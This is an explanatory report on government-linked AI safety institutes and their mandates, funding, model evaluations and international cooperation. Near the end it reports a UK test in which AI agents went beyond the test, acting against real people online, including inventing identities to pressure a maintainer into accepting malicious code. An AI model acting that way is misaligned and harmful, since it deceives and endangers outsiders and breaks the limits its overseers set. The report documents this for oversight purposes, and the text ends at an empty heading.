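# The role of government-linked research institutes in international AI safety cooperation

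## What these institutes are and how they came about

Since 2023, several governments have set up or funded research institutes that test the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Many of these institutes also compare methods with their foreign counterparts, run joint tests and send staff to international talks about the risks of AI. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same month. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France and China now have bodies with a similar purpose, though some have much closer ties to the state than others.

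It is unclear what government-linked institutes can do together for international cooperation that governments, companies and independent scientists cannot. Governments already negotiate with one another, AI companies know their own models better than any outsider does, and scientists from rival countries can meet without a state institute. A reasonable first guess is that the institutes connect people who can test a model with people who hold state secrets and answer to ministers. But closeness to the state also obliges an institute to guard its government's secrets, and sometimes to take its government's side in a rivalry, so it could hinder cooperation about as easily as help it.

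### Three kinds of institute

A government-linked institute is a research body that a state runs, funds or formally designates, whether it sits inside a ministry or outside it. "AI safety institute" is a narrower term, for a government-linked institute whose main task is to test advanced AI models and study their risks. (Some of them have since dropped the word "safety" from their names.)

The British and American institutes are units inside ministries. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Department of Commerce. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) argues that this position probably helped both institutes negotiate access to models, since companies that refused to cooperate risked stricter rules later. It may also have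 given them sensitive information from other agencies. The drawback is that the institutes can be moved when a government reorganises its ministries. UK AISI spent its first years in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Andy Burnham's incoming government scrapped in July 2026, according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. The government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, according to that department's official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*.

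Other states have given the job to a university or spread it across several institutions. Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre, an existing body at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*). In France, the metrology laboratory LNE and the computer science institute Inria announced a joint evaluation programme in May 2024. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is a network of Chinese institutions that dates from February 2025. An earlier "Chinese AI Safety Network" already had a website in 2024, but Araujo and colleagues found few signs of government involvement in it and little published information about what it did.

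Other institutes are state-funded laboratories that build AI models themselves. The main Chinese examples are the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI. Researchers at these laboratories know from practice how developers train a large model, which staff at a body that only tests models have to learn second-hand. The laboratories also have an interest in defending their own models, and in this respect they are closer to AI companies than to UK AISI.

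The European Union's AI Office represents the EU among the AI safety institutes, but it is primarily a regulator. It can demand information from developers and impose sanctions, as Variengien and Martinet (2024) point out in *AI Safety Institutes*. The British and American institutes have no regulatory powers. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 article in Transformer, notes that no AI company has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, the American institute.

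### What the institutes test, and the terms they use

The institutes concentrate on advanced, or "frontier", AI models. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI safety summit in November 2023, defines these as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The models that meet this definition change as the technology improves. A model that counted as frontier in 2023 is ordinary by now, so an institute has to keep rebuilding its tests.

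An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. In a simple evaluation, testers give the model a set of tasks they know how to score, such as answering questions about handling a pathogen or breaking into a deliberately weak computer system, and count how many it completes. By May 2024, UK AISI had tested whether models could help with cyber-attacks, whether they had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, and whether they could carry out long sequences of actions on their own in ways that people might struggle to control. It had also looked at jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions.

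A high score on such a test shows that a model has an ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one. Variengien and Martinet note that nobody can yet measure the upper limit of a model's abilities with confidence, and that tools added later can extend what it does. A model that fails a hacking task today might pass it with better supporting software.

Developers add safeguards to keep a model from helping with harmful requests, for instance by training it to refuse or by filtering its answers. Safeguards make testing harder because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 press release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Ordinary customers and academics do not normally get such access.

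The agreements in that release, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, also provide for pre-deployment access, which lets outside testers examine a model before its release. NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet public. How much a tester can learn depends on the type of access. With "black-box" access, the tester sends the model questions and reads the answers. "White-box" access also lets the tester examine the model's inner workings. Variengien and Martinet think that thorough evaluation may need more than the black-box access that companies usually offer.

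This bargaining is unnecessary for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run it. An institute can download such a model from a rival country and test it without asking permission. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 (NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the assessment under the centre's current name). Anyone in any country can also download the model to misuse it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

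Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm. The usual examples are someone using an AI model to help build mass-casualty weapons, and humans losing control of AI systems. Existential risk is the extreme case, a threat to humanity's survival or whole future.

Governments discuss these risks in official, or "track 1", dialogues, while scientists and other experts discuss them in unofficial, or "track 2", dialogues without speaking for their governments. Staff of government-linked institutes do not clearly belong to either group. A civil servant at UK AISI can hardly take part as a private individual, while a scientist from a state-funded laboratory may attend as a private expert and still have influence with officials at home.

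### From a British taskforce to an international network

Until late 2023, governments learned about the risks of frontier models mainly through briefings from the companies that made them. These developers had no common standard for how they tested their models or how well. Unlike a public institute, they also had a commercial interest in the results, as CSIS argues in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). There were also some tests they could not run, because, as Variengien and Martinet point out, certain evaluations that touch national security require sensitive information that only authorised government bodies may handle. For example, an evaluator needs to know the correct answer to judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work, and governments keep some of those answers secret.

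Britain moved first, announcing a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million and renaming it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In November, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where participating companies committed to independent testing of their latest models. Mohanty and Bharadwaj regard that commitment as a real shift away from company briefings. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the same time and recruited well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Irving. The US institute later hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback. Japan founded its institute in February 2024.

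CSIS compares the new institutes to the US agency that crash-tests cars and publishes star ratings, which manufacturers came to use in their advertising. The comparison is only partly apt because the car agency's crash data feed into binding national standards, whereas American AI companies share details of their models voluntarily, as the Associated Press stressed in a report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An institute that depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests has some reason to stay on good terms with them, and Araujo and colleagues list this closeness among the main criticisms of the model.

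The institutes had an international role from the start. The British government promised at the launch that its institute would share its findings worldwide, and in April 2024 the British and American institutes signed a memorandum to work together. The main reason is that the risks from a model extend beyond the developer's country. People in dozens of countries can use a model within hours of its release, and a pathogen or malicious software made with its help would spread regardless of borders.

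Governments also had more practical reasons to cooperate. Pooling the work saves money and scarce staff. CSIS also argued that common definitions would spare companies from having to prove a model safe by a different measure in each jurisdiction. For most governments, cooperation was also the only way to get test results. Britain and the United States had the testers and the relationships with leading developers, while Japan's institute said it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on evaluations from partners abroad. Araujo and colleagues expected the Canadian and European bodies to depend on Britain and the United States in much the same way.

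In May 2024, at a second summit, held in Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science. On the basis of that statement, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. (The Network took a longer name without the word "safety" in December 2025.) The statement committed its signatories to very little. It referred to "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes and listed joint research, shared resources and the exchange of evaluations as things cooperation "may include", but it set no goals, deadlines or procedures.

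The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Australia and Kenya. Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement, and two countries that had, Germany and Italy, were not members. China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but did not sign the Seoul statement or join the Network. The other members could therefore discuss American models with the United States, but had no Chinese member to consult about Chinese models.

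### The changes of name

Within seven months of the San Francisco meeting, the two leading institutes had dropped "safety" from their names. The British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change to AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better matched the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a team on criminal misuse, in partnership with the interior ministry. The government also said the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech (quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*).

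Some critics read this as a turn towards the military. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) pointed to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The criticism has some merit, but the core of the testing seems to have changed less than the name. Weapons and cyber-attacks were already on the institute's list of risks in 2024. Loss of control also stayed on the agenda. In his statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. He also promised to test models wherever they came from, open or closed, and to share the research with Britain's allies.

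The American change came on 3 June 2025 and was more openly political. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that earlier policy had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The renamed centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of human control is not among the examples. The centre was also to assess the AI systems of "adversaries" and search them for hidden backdoors.

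The American institute got a third name in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though the order gives both terms the same meaning, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Probably because of the order, the press was calling CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, by 12 October, as in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The centre's list of tasks is worded almost exactly as it was in June 2025, and CAISI remains the more convenient name because almost all of the centre's record predates the change.

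For international cooperation, the wording of the institutes' mandates probably matters more than their names. The AI Security Institute describes its mission as equipping "governments", in the plural, with a scientific understanding of the risks. CAISI is instructed to represent American interests, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and secure American dominance of international standards. Both mandates allow an institute to share test methods with foreign colleagues, but some of CAISI's foreign colleagues work for the governments whose rules it is supposed to resist.

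## How the institutes differ in mandate, money and independence

Researchers have compared the institutes mainly through public documents, such as mandates, founding statements, budget announcements, membership lists and websites. Oliver Guest, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, co-wrote the three fullest comparisons, which date from 2024 and 2025. The three studies therefore share much the same idea of what an AI safety institute does, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be.

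### The first wave

In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with something like an AI safety institute. They described the British, American and Japanese institutes in detail and called them the "first wave", because all three grew out of the process around the Bletchley summit. They used the other four only for comparison, because the EU's AI Office has a much wider mandate, Canada and Singapore had published too little about their institutes, and France seemed to put innovation ahead of safety.

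The first-wave institutes belong to government, employ mainly technical specialists, concentrate on the safety of advanced models and have no power to regulate. Some of this similarity comes from how the first wave was defined. Regulatory powers counted as a reason to exclude a body, so the institutes' lack of them is largely a matter of definition.

The paper identifies research, standards and cooperation as the institutes' three core functions, with evaluations central to each. An institute runs evaluations as research, turns the better ones into guidelines for developers, and uses them as a common language with foreign colleagues. But institutes that describe their functions in nearly the same words did quite different things. By October 2024 only UK AISI had published substantial evaluation work. The American institute had detailed plans and a draft guide on managing the misuse of powerful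 models. Britain left standard-setting to a separate body, the AI Standards Hub.

The paper also lists three criticisms of the model, one of which is that the institutes are too narrow. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had argued that developers can game safety tests, and that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in a hospital or a bank. Critics in the United States complained instead that a focus on safety would hold back American companies competing with China.

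Another criticism, duplication, matters more for international cooperation. In 2024 each institute was running general tests that had little to do with its own country, so each new institute would probably add less than the one before. Araujo and colleagues suggested a division of labour in which, for instance, Japan and the Netherlands would specialise in overseeing computing power because of their place in the semiconductor supply chain. They also noted that if one institute only does research and another sits inside a regulator, it is unclear how they should share information about a model's abilities, since a developer may not want the regulator to have it. They also proposed different levels of Network membership, in which core members would see most of the information and in return accept limits on how they use their role, while outer members would see less and keep more freedom.

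The remaining criticism is that the institutes are too close to industry. To address this, the paper recommended openness and a strict separation, with the institutes doing the science and other agencies doing the regulating. It acknowledged the argument for combining the two roles, that an agency with both the experts and the legal powers would write sounder rules, but did not settle the question. It also left open how to handle trade secrets. Companies would like to deal with one set of requirements instead of ten, but they also want to know who will see the information they hand over.

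### Chinese counterparts before there was an official one

China had no official institute in October 2024, so a foreign institute that wanted a Chinese partner had to work out whom to approach. Elmgren and Guest (2024) drew up a list of candidates in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. They went through English-language reports on AI governance in China, searched in Mandarin on Google and the Chinese search engine Sogou, and repeated the search within Chinese government documents. To be listed, a body had to be part of the government or closely linked to it, and had to perform at least one of the three core functions. If that function was only a sideline, there had to be more than one sign of activity.

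The second criterion is harder to apply in China than in Britain. The Communist Party has extensive control over universities, and officials have considerable influence over companies, so almost any Chinese institution has some link to the state. Elmgren and Guest therefore included academic and commercial groups only if their connections to policymakers were unusually close. Choosing search terms was also difficult, because the Mandarin word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese body that works on "AI safety" may be studying loss of control or checking that a chatbot does not criticise the Party, and some do both within the same set of tests.

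They judged five bodies to be the most promising partners:

- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry, for evaluations;
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory, for technical research, evaluations and cooperation;
- TC260, a committee of the national standards body, for standards;
- the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, for cooperation;
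- the Beijing Academy of AI, which the city of Beijing and the science ministry fund, also for cooperation.

Elmgren and Guest thought Peng Cheng Laboratory a less suitable partner because of its close links to the Chinese military, although it supplies computing power for Chinese research, has helped train advanced models and has a director who warns publicly about severe AI accidents. They called the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) an undesirable partner because it is the country's main online censor, especially if the exchange would spread knowledge with military uses. Yet companies need a CAC review before they can offer a generative AI product to the Chinese public, and Elmgren and Guest expected that if China ever blocked a model on safety grounds, the CAC would do it.

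A foreign institute that followed this advice would therefore talk to people who understand the risks but cannot stop a release, and avoid the officials who can. That may well suit sharing test methods, but it is a poor way to arrange a joint response to a dangerous model.

### CnAISDA

Four months later China presented an official counterpart, a coalition. Its members include all the recommended partners except TC260, if Tsinghua University is counted in place of its governance institute, which makes four of the five. IAPS said in an August 2025 note on the web page for its earlier study, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, that the study had already described most of the members.

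The main source on the new body is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents, so it is a better guide to motives than a study of published papers alone.

By one account, the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute came from a small group of Chinese experts who were well connected abroad and in government. Some had worried about catastrophic risk since the late 2010s. When Britain and the United States founded their institutes in 2023, the group saw a reason for China to have one too. Several Chinese speakers publicly supported the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024. In July the Party leadership set the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", without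 specifying which risks it should cover. Rival groups then made what looked like bids for the role. Institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites presented as those of a Chinese AI safety institute.

The coalition spared the government from choosing between them. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project, lists eight members:

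- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of AI
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

The new municipal institutes in Beijing and Shanghai are missing, although CnAISDA's website lists the Beijing institute's director, Zeng Yi, among its experts.

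CCID's inclusion surprised Singer and colleagues most, because it belongs to the industry ministry and has little connection to AI. It may have been included to provide administrative support, as it does for more than twenty other organisations, or to represent industrial interests against the safety researchers. CCID also offers testing services to the military industry. A cautious foreign partner applying the standard that counted against Peng Cheng Laboratory would want to know how much access CCID has to what the other members receive.

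Tsinghua is the centre of the coalition. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are there, and so are its best-known supporters: Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Fu does not appear on its website, but she announced CnAISDA in Paris and wrote that it had been set up "with government support".

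In June 2025 it was unclear which part of the government gave that support. Singer and colleagues thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the powerful economic planning agency. They suspected that the government mainly wanted a place in international discussions, and that worry about catastrophic risk came second. The name fits this reading, since "safety" comes before "development" in English but after it in Mandarin.

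Researchers who studied CnAISDA found no staff, research team or budget of its own, and its website existed only in English. They saw few signs that it would take on work inside China, such as testing models or supervising developers. Several members do test models, but they did so before CnAISDA was formed and they use their own staff. The researchers' most favourable judgement was that, even without new capacity, CnAISDA gives foreigners a clear "docking point", which had been missing in 2024.

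AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by the same three authors, followed the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. By then the government's backing for CnAISDA was less doubtful, because an NDRC official had confirmed it in public, but CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff or budget. At the conference it reissued, under its own name, a set of safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek, the best known of the companies abroad, signed the 2024 version but was absent from the reissue.

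Since then China has put more visible effort into other channels. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with 29 founding members including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Its members are states, so it does not replace a body of scientists, but its launch means that CnAISDA is no longer the obvious sign of China's willingness to discuss AI outside the United Nations.

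The gap in testing also remained. In autumn 2026, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and the AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin wrote in a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that China still had no specialised central body for AI safety. The CAC, the NDRC and at least two ministries share oversight. Many of the most capable experts work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models or order changes to them. Lee and Hedlin do not mention CnAISDA, although their commentary is about how Beijing could get the information it would need to report AI incidents to Washington. The omission is weak evidence, but it is consistent with CnAISDA representing China abroad and having little part in supervising companies at home.

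### Money, staff and legal powers

Published funding figures are patchy and mostly second-hand. Araujo and colleagues took theirs largely from a September 2024 article by another think tank, and Lee and Hedlin name no source for the two budgets they give.

| Body | Money and staff in October 2024, from Araujo and colleagues | Later figures | Legal power over developers | Ties to developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
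| UK AISI | £100 million until 2030; dozens of researchers | June 2025: £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff, from Singer and colleagues. Autumn 2026: nearly $90 million a year, from Delo | None | Developers give access voluntarily |
| CAISI | $10 million for 2024/25; about a dozen staff | Autumn 2026: $15 million a year, from Delo | None | Voluntary testing agreements |
| Japan's institute | Budget unclear | – | None | Collects information from companies and encourages them to work together |
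| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set up | – | Regulates AI across the EU | Supervises developers |
| CnAISDA | Not yet founded | Second half of 2025: no staff or budget of its own, from AI Frontiers | None reported | Some members build models themselves |

The British figures conflict. £100 million until 2030 is less than £20 million a year, well under half of the £50 million that Singer and colleagues report. The most likely explanation is that the £100 million was the starting money for the taskforce that preceded the institute. The latest figure, $90 million, is about £66 million at the exchange rate Singer and colleagues use, which would mean growth of about a third over their figure.

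Even with a generous allowance for error, Britain spends several times as much on its institute as the United States does. But American developers produced 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers produced one, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which Lee and Hedlin cite. Both countries therefore have a reason to cooperate, since Britain has more money for testing and the United States has jurisdiction over the developers.

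A budget is only a rough guide to what an institute can do. CAISI's 40 or more evaluations are a lot for an organisation of its reported size. A unit inside a large agency can also borrow expertise that does not appear in its own budget. CnAISDA, by contrast, cannot direct its members' laboratories and large staffs.

The institutes' legal powers differ less than those of the governments behind them. No other US federal agency makes up for CAISI's lack of legal powers. According to Lee and Hedlin, no federal law requires developers to report dangerous abilities or safety incidents to the government, though some US states have such laws. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadlines for reporting and does not require them to inform a regulator.

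In China, agencies other than the institutes hold the power to restrict AI products. The CAC, for example, can keep a product off the market. By the autumn of 2026 the government had also sent CAC and NDRC officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. Lee and Hedlin complain that some of the agencies with authority lack the technical ability to use it well. A foreign institute therefore has no single Chinese partner that can both assess a model and act on the result.

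### Six conditions for a useful partner

None of these studies sets out to define a good foreign partner, but the qualities they praise and the defects they criticise come down to six conditions:

1. Technical competence. The staff can design a sound test and recognise a bad one.
2. Access to models. The institute can examine the models that matter, preferably before release.
3. Independence from developers. It can report a result that embarrasses a company at home.
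4. A line to decision-makers. Its findings reach officials who are able to act on them.
5. Ability to keep secrets. It can protect what a company or a foreign institute confides in it, from other parts of its own government if necessary.
6. Political continuity. Its staff, mandate and agreements survive a change of government.

Meeting all six at once is hard because several of them conflict. Access and independence conflict most clearly, since an institute that relies on developers' goodwill has reason not to offend them. Legal powers would remove that dependence but turn the institute into a regulator. Companies would then have reason to tell it only what the law requires, and foreign institutes might hesitate to share anything that could start an enforcement case. Araujo and colleagues thought the first-wave institutes had benefited from staying out of regulation, partly because it kept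 them out of political fights. It is less certain that this would hold once the risks are more serious, since goodwill is least reliable when a test result threatens a major release.

Institutes also find it hard to be technically competent without ties to the AI industry. Even CAICT has such ties, although it builds no leading model, unlike the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI. It manages the main Chinese industry alliance, and Elmgren and Guest suspect that companies submit to its tests largely because they can show customers a good score. If so, CAICT has some reason not to make its tests too hard. UK AISI and CAISI are less exposed to this pressure because they sell nothing, though they recruit from the same small pool of people as developers.

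Closeness to government has the most mixed effects. It gives an institute influence and foreign partners a reason to take its word seriously. UK AISI's move to the Cabinet Office probably helped in this respect. But an institute close to ministers is exposed to their politics. The American institute's founding director resigned shortly after the change of president in 2025, and the new administration then rewrote the institute's mandate. The change also affected the Network. Singer and colleagues report that $3.8 million of the $11 million the United States had committed to it was to come through the US Agency for International Development, which the same administration largely dismantled.

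A university institute is better protected from such changes. Tsinghua's experts took part in international discussions on AI well before CnAISDA existed, and they would presumably continue if it disappeared. But they can promise much less than a government body can. Xue Lan, for example, can advise the State Council but cannot commit it to anything.

Influence also conflicts with secrecy. If an institute's findings go quickly to ministers and security agencies, confidential material from a foreign partner may too. This worry is behind the low marks for Peng Cheng Laboratory and the CAC, and it applies in both directions. A Chinese scientist who tells CAISI about a weakness in a Chinese model is informing a body instructed to assess the AI systems of "adversaries". An institute with very good access to its own government may therefore be well placed to pass on a warning but unsuitable for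 sharing technical secrets.

Government restrictions can also make an institute harder to work with, even if the institute itself has not changed. Five months after Elmgren and Guest recommended the Beijing Academy of AI as a partner, the US government put it on the Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with a listed body or transferring technology to it. Conversation is still allowed, but AI Frontiers notes that the boundary is unclear in a technical field like AI, where explaining how to run a test might count as a transfer, and cautious lawyers will advise against it. British or Singaporean institutes can still deal with the academy more easily than CAISI can.

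Public documents help in judging some of the six conditions. Publications give an idea of an institute's competence, and laws establish who can demand access. Independence is much harder to judge from documents, because every institute claims it and the claim is not tested until a result is inconvenient. Secrecy is even harder to judge, because keeping a confidence leaves no record and an institute that breaks one will try to hide it.

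Influence is difficult to trace even with interviews. In April 2025 the Party's Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". CnAISDA had asked for early warning thresholds in its founding document two months before. Singer and colleagues take such language as a sign that the experts around CnAISDA may be shaping the leadership's thinking. They may be right, but officials and experts could equally have been reading the same reports, and the founders of a new institute have good reason to tell interviewers that it matters.

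Written promises are the least reliable evidence. Experts had argued for the international safety commitments from the Seoul summit, and three Chinese companies had signed them by early 2025. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments by the second half of that year, and compliance elsewhere was patchy.

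## What the British and American institutes find when they test models

The tests that UK AISI and CAISI publish allow a first check on the two institutes' competence and independence. The institutes are easiest to compare on cyber-attacks, because both have tested some of the same models in that area.

### How an evaluation proceeds

The institutes test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. In October 2026, The Indian Express reported that UK AISI receives models before deployment under such agreements, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The agreements do not guarantee access to every model. In September 2026, UK AISI disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The White House had reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from British testers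 around that time.

The institute and the developer also have to agree on what the testers can do with the model. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, the institute can have the developer's classifiers (the filters that block dangerous requests) switched off for its cyber tests.

The institute then chooses a risk and builds tasks for it. For cyber-attacks, UK AISI has a suite of 96 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, while the hardest usually require more than ten years of experience. Many are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden item called the flag. These are simple to score because the model either retrieves the flag or does not.

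A language model only produces text. To let it act, the testers connect it to software that runs its commands and returns the results, so that it can base its next command on them. They also set a budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI usually allows 2.5 million tokens for a short task and up to 100 million for a simulated network. The budget strongly affects the result. In the network tests, recent models were still making progress when they reached the limit, so their scores are a lower bound on what they can do.

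Test scores are easier to interpret when models are compared with human experts. UK AISI timed experts on more than a third of its short tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. It combines these times with the models' success rates to calculate a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, at 16 minutes of expert work. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with every eight months in its November 2025 estimate.

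The trend is probably real, since the February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Results from METR, an American non-profit that tests models on software tasks, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The values for the newest models are much less certain. UK AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. By May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time, so the suite could no longer measure the limits of their abilities.

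The results go first to the government, to help it judge how fast the risk is growing. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, then turns them into advice for businesses. UK AISI publishes much less about what it tells developers. Outsiders get a summary with scores, charts and caveats, but usually not the tasks, because a developer could train a model on them. CAISI keeps some of its tests private for the same reason. Keeping tasks private makes the scores more trustworthy but also harder to check, so a foreign institute that wants to repeat a test needs the cooperation of the institute that built it.

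### A simulated attack on a company network

UK AISI's best-known test is "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Unlike the short tasks, which measure single skills, this test measures whether a model can plan, keep track of what it has learned and recover from mistakes over a long operation.

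In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of the simulated network attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The later steps take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so these averages are a rough measure of progress, and a model that reaches step 16 has done less than half the work.

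In May, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement when taken alone. If each version's attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for the older version and 26% to 88% for the newer one, so the two overlap widely. If the versions were equally good, chance alone would split nine successes in twenty attempts at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. A second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence, because the April version never completed it and the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

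A single success, on the other hand, proves that a model can carry out the attack. The exact rate may matter little to a defender, because an attacker can try again. With a 30% chance each time, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts are also cheap. UK AISI paid roughly $85 for a full run with Opus 4.6.

Ten failures would prove much less, because a model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. All the attempts take place on the same network, so even a thousand of them would not show how the model would do on a different one.

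The simulated network is also easier to attack than most real ones. It has no active defenders and lacks common security tools, and the model is not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. A real attacker who needed five attempts might be discovered during the first. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable systems once it has access to the network, and said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The institute plans to add active defenders to future versions of the test.

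### Agents that went beyond the test

In late July 2026 one of UK AISI's cyber tests went wrong. The institute was comparing an existing simulated network with a new one, using seven models in a total of 122 runs. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour, then searched the records of all 122.

They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, directed at real people and organisations on the open internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. In the most serious case, an agent (a model acting on its own over many steps) tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve the code, but that person refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American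 reported that the institute nevertheless regarded the episode as its clearest example so far of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

The conditions of the test explain part of this. UK AISI gave the agents internet access, ran them with the developers' classifiers switched off, and did not tell them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty instruction also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by permitted means. In other runs, the agent had everything it needed but still went beyond the test. It is unclear whether the agents understood that their targets were real.

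Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about a fifth, contained at least one unsanctioned action, but that is not a rate to expect elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent, and the runs were not independent, because some later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

The episode gives foreign institutes and developers that might lend UK AISI a model reasons both to trust it and to be wary. The institute published a failure of its own monitoring and named two companies whose goodwill it depends on, which is good evidence of independence. It also admitted that it had not reconsidered the risks of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It has promised finer controls on internet access, as well as monitoring that can block an action during a test, and it plans an outside review by METR.

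### Testing a rival's model without its consent

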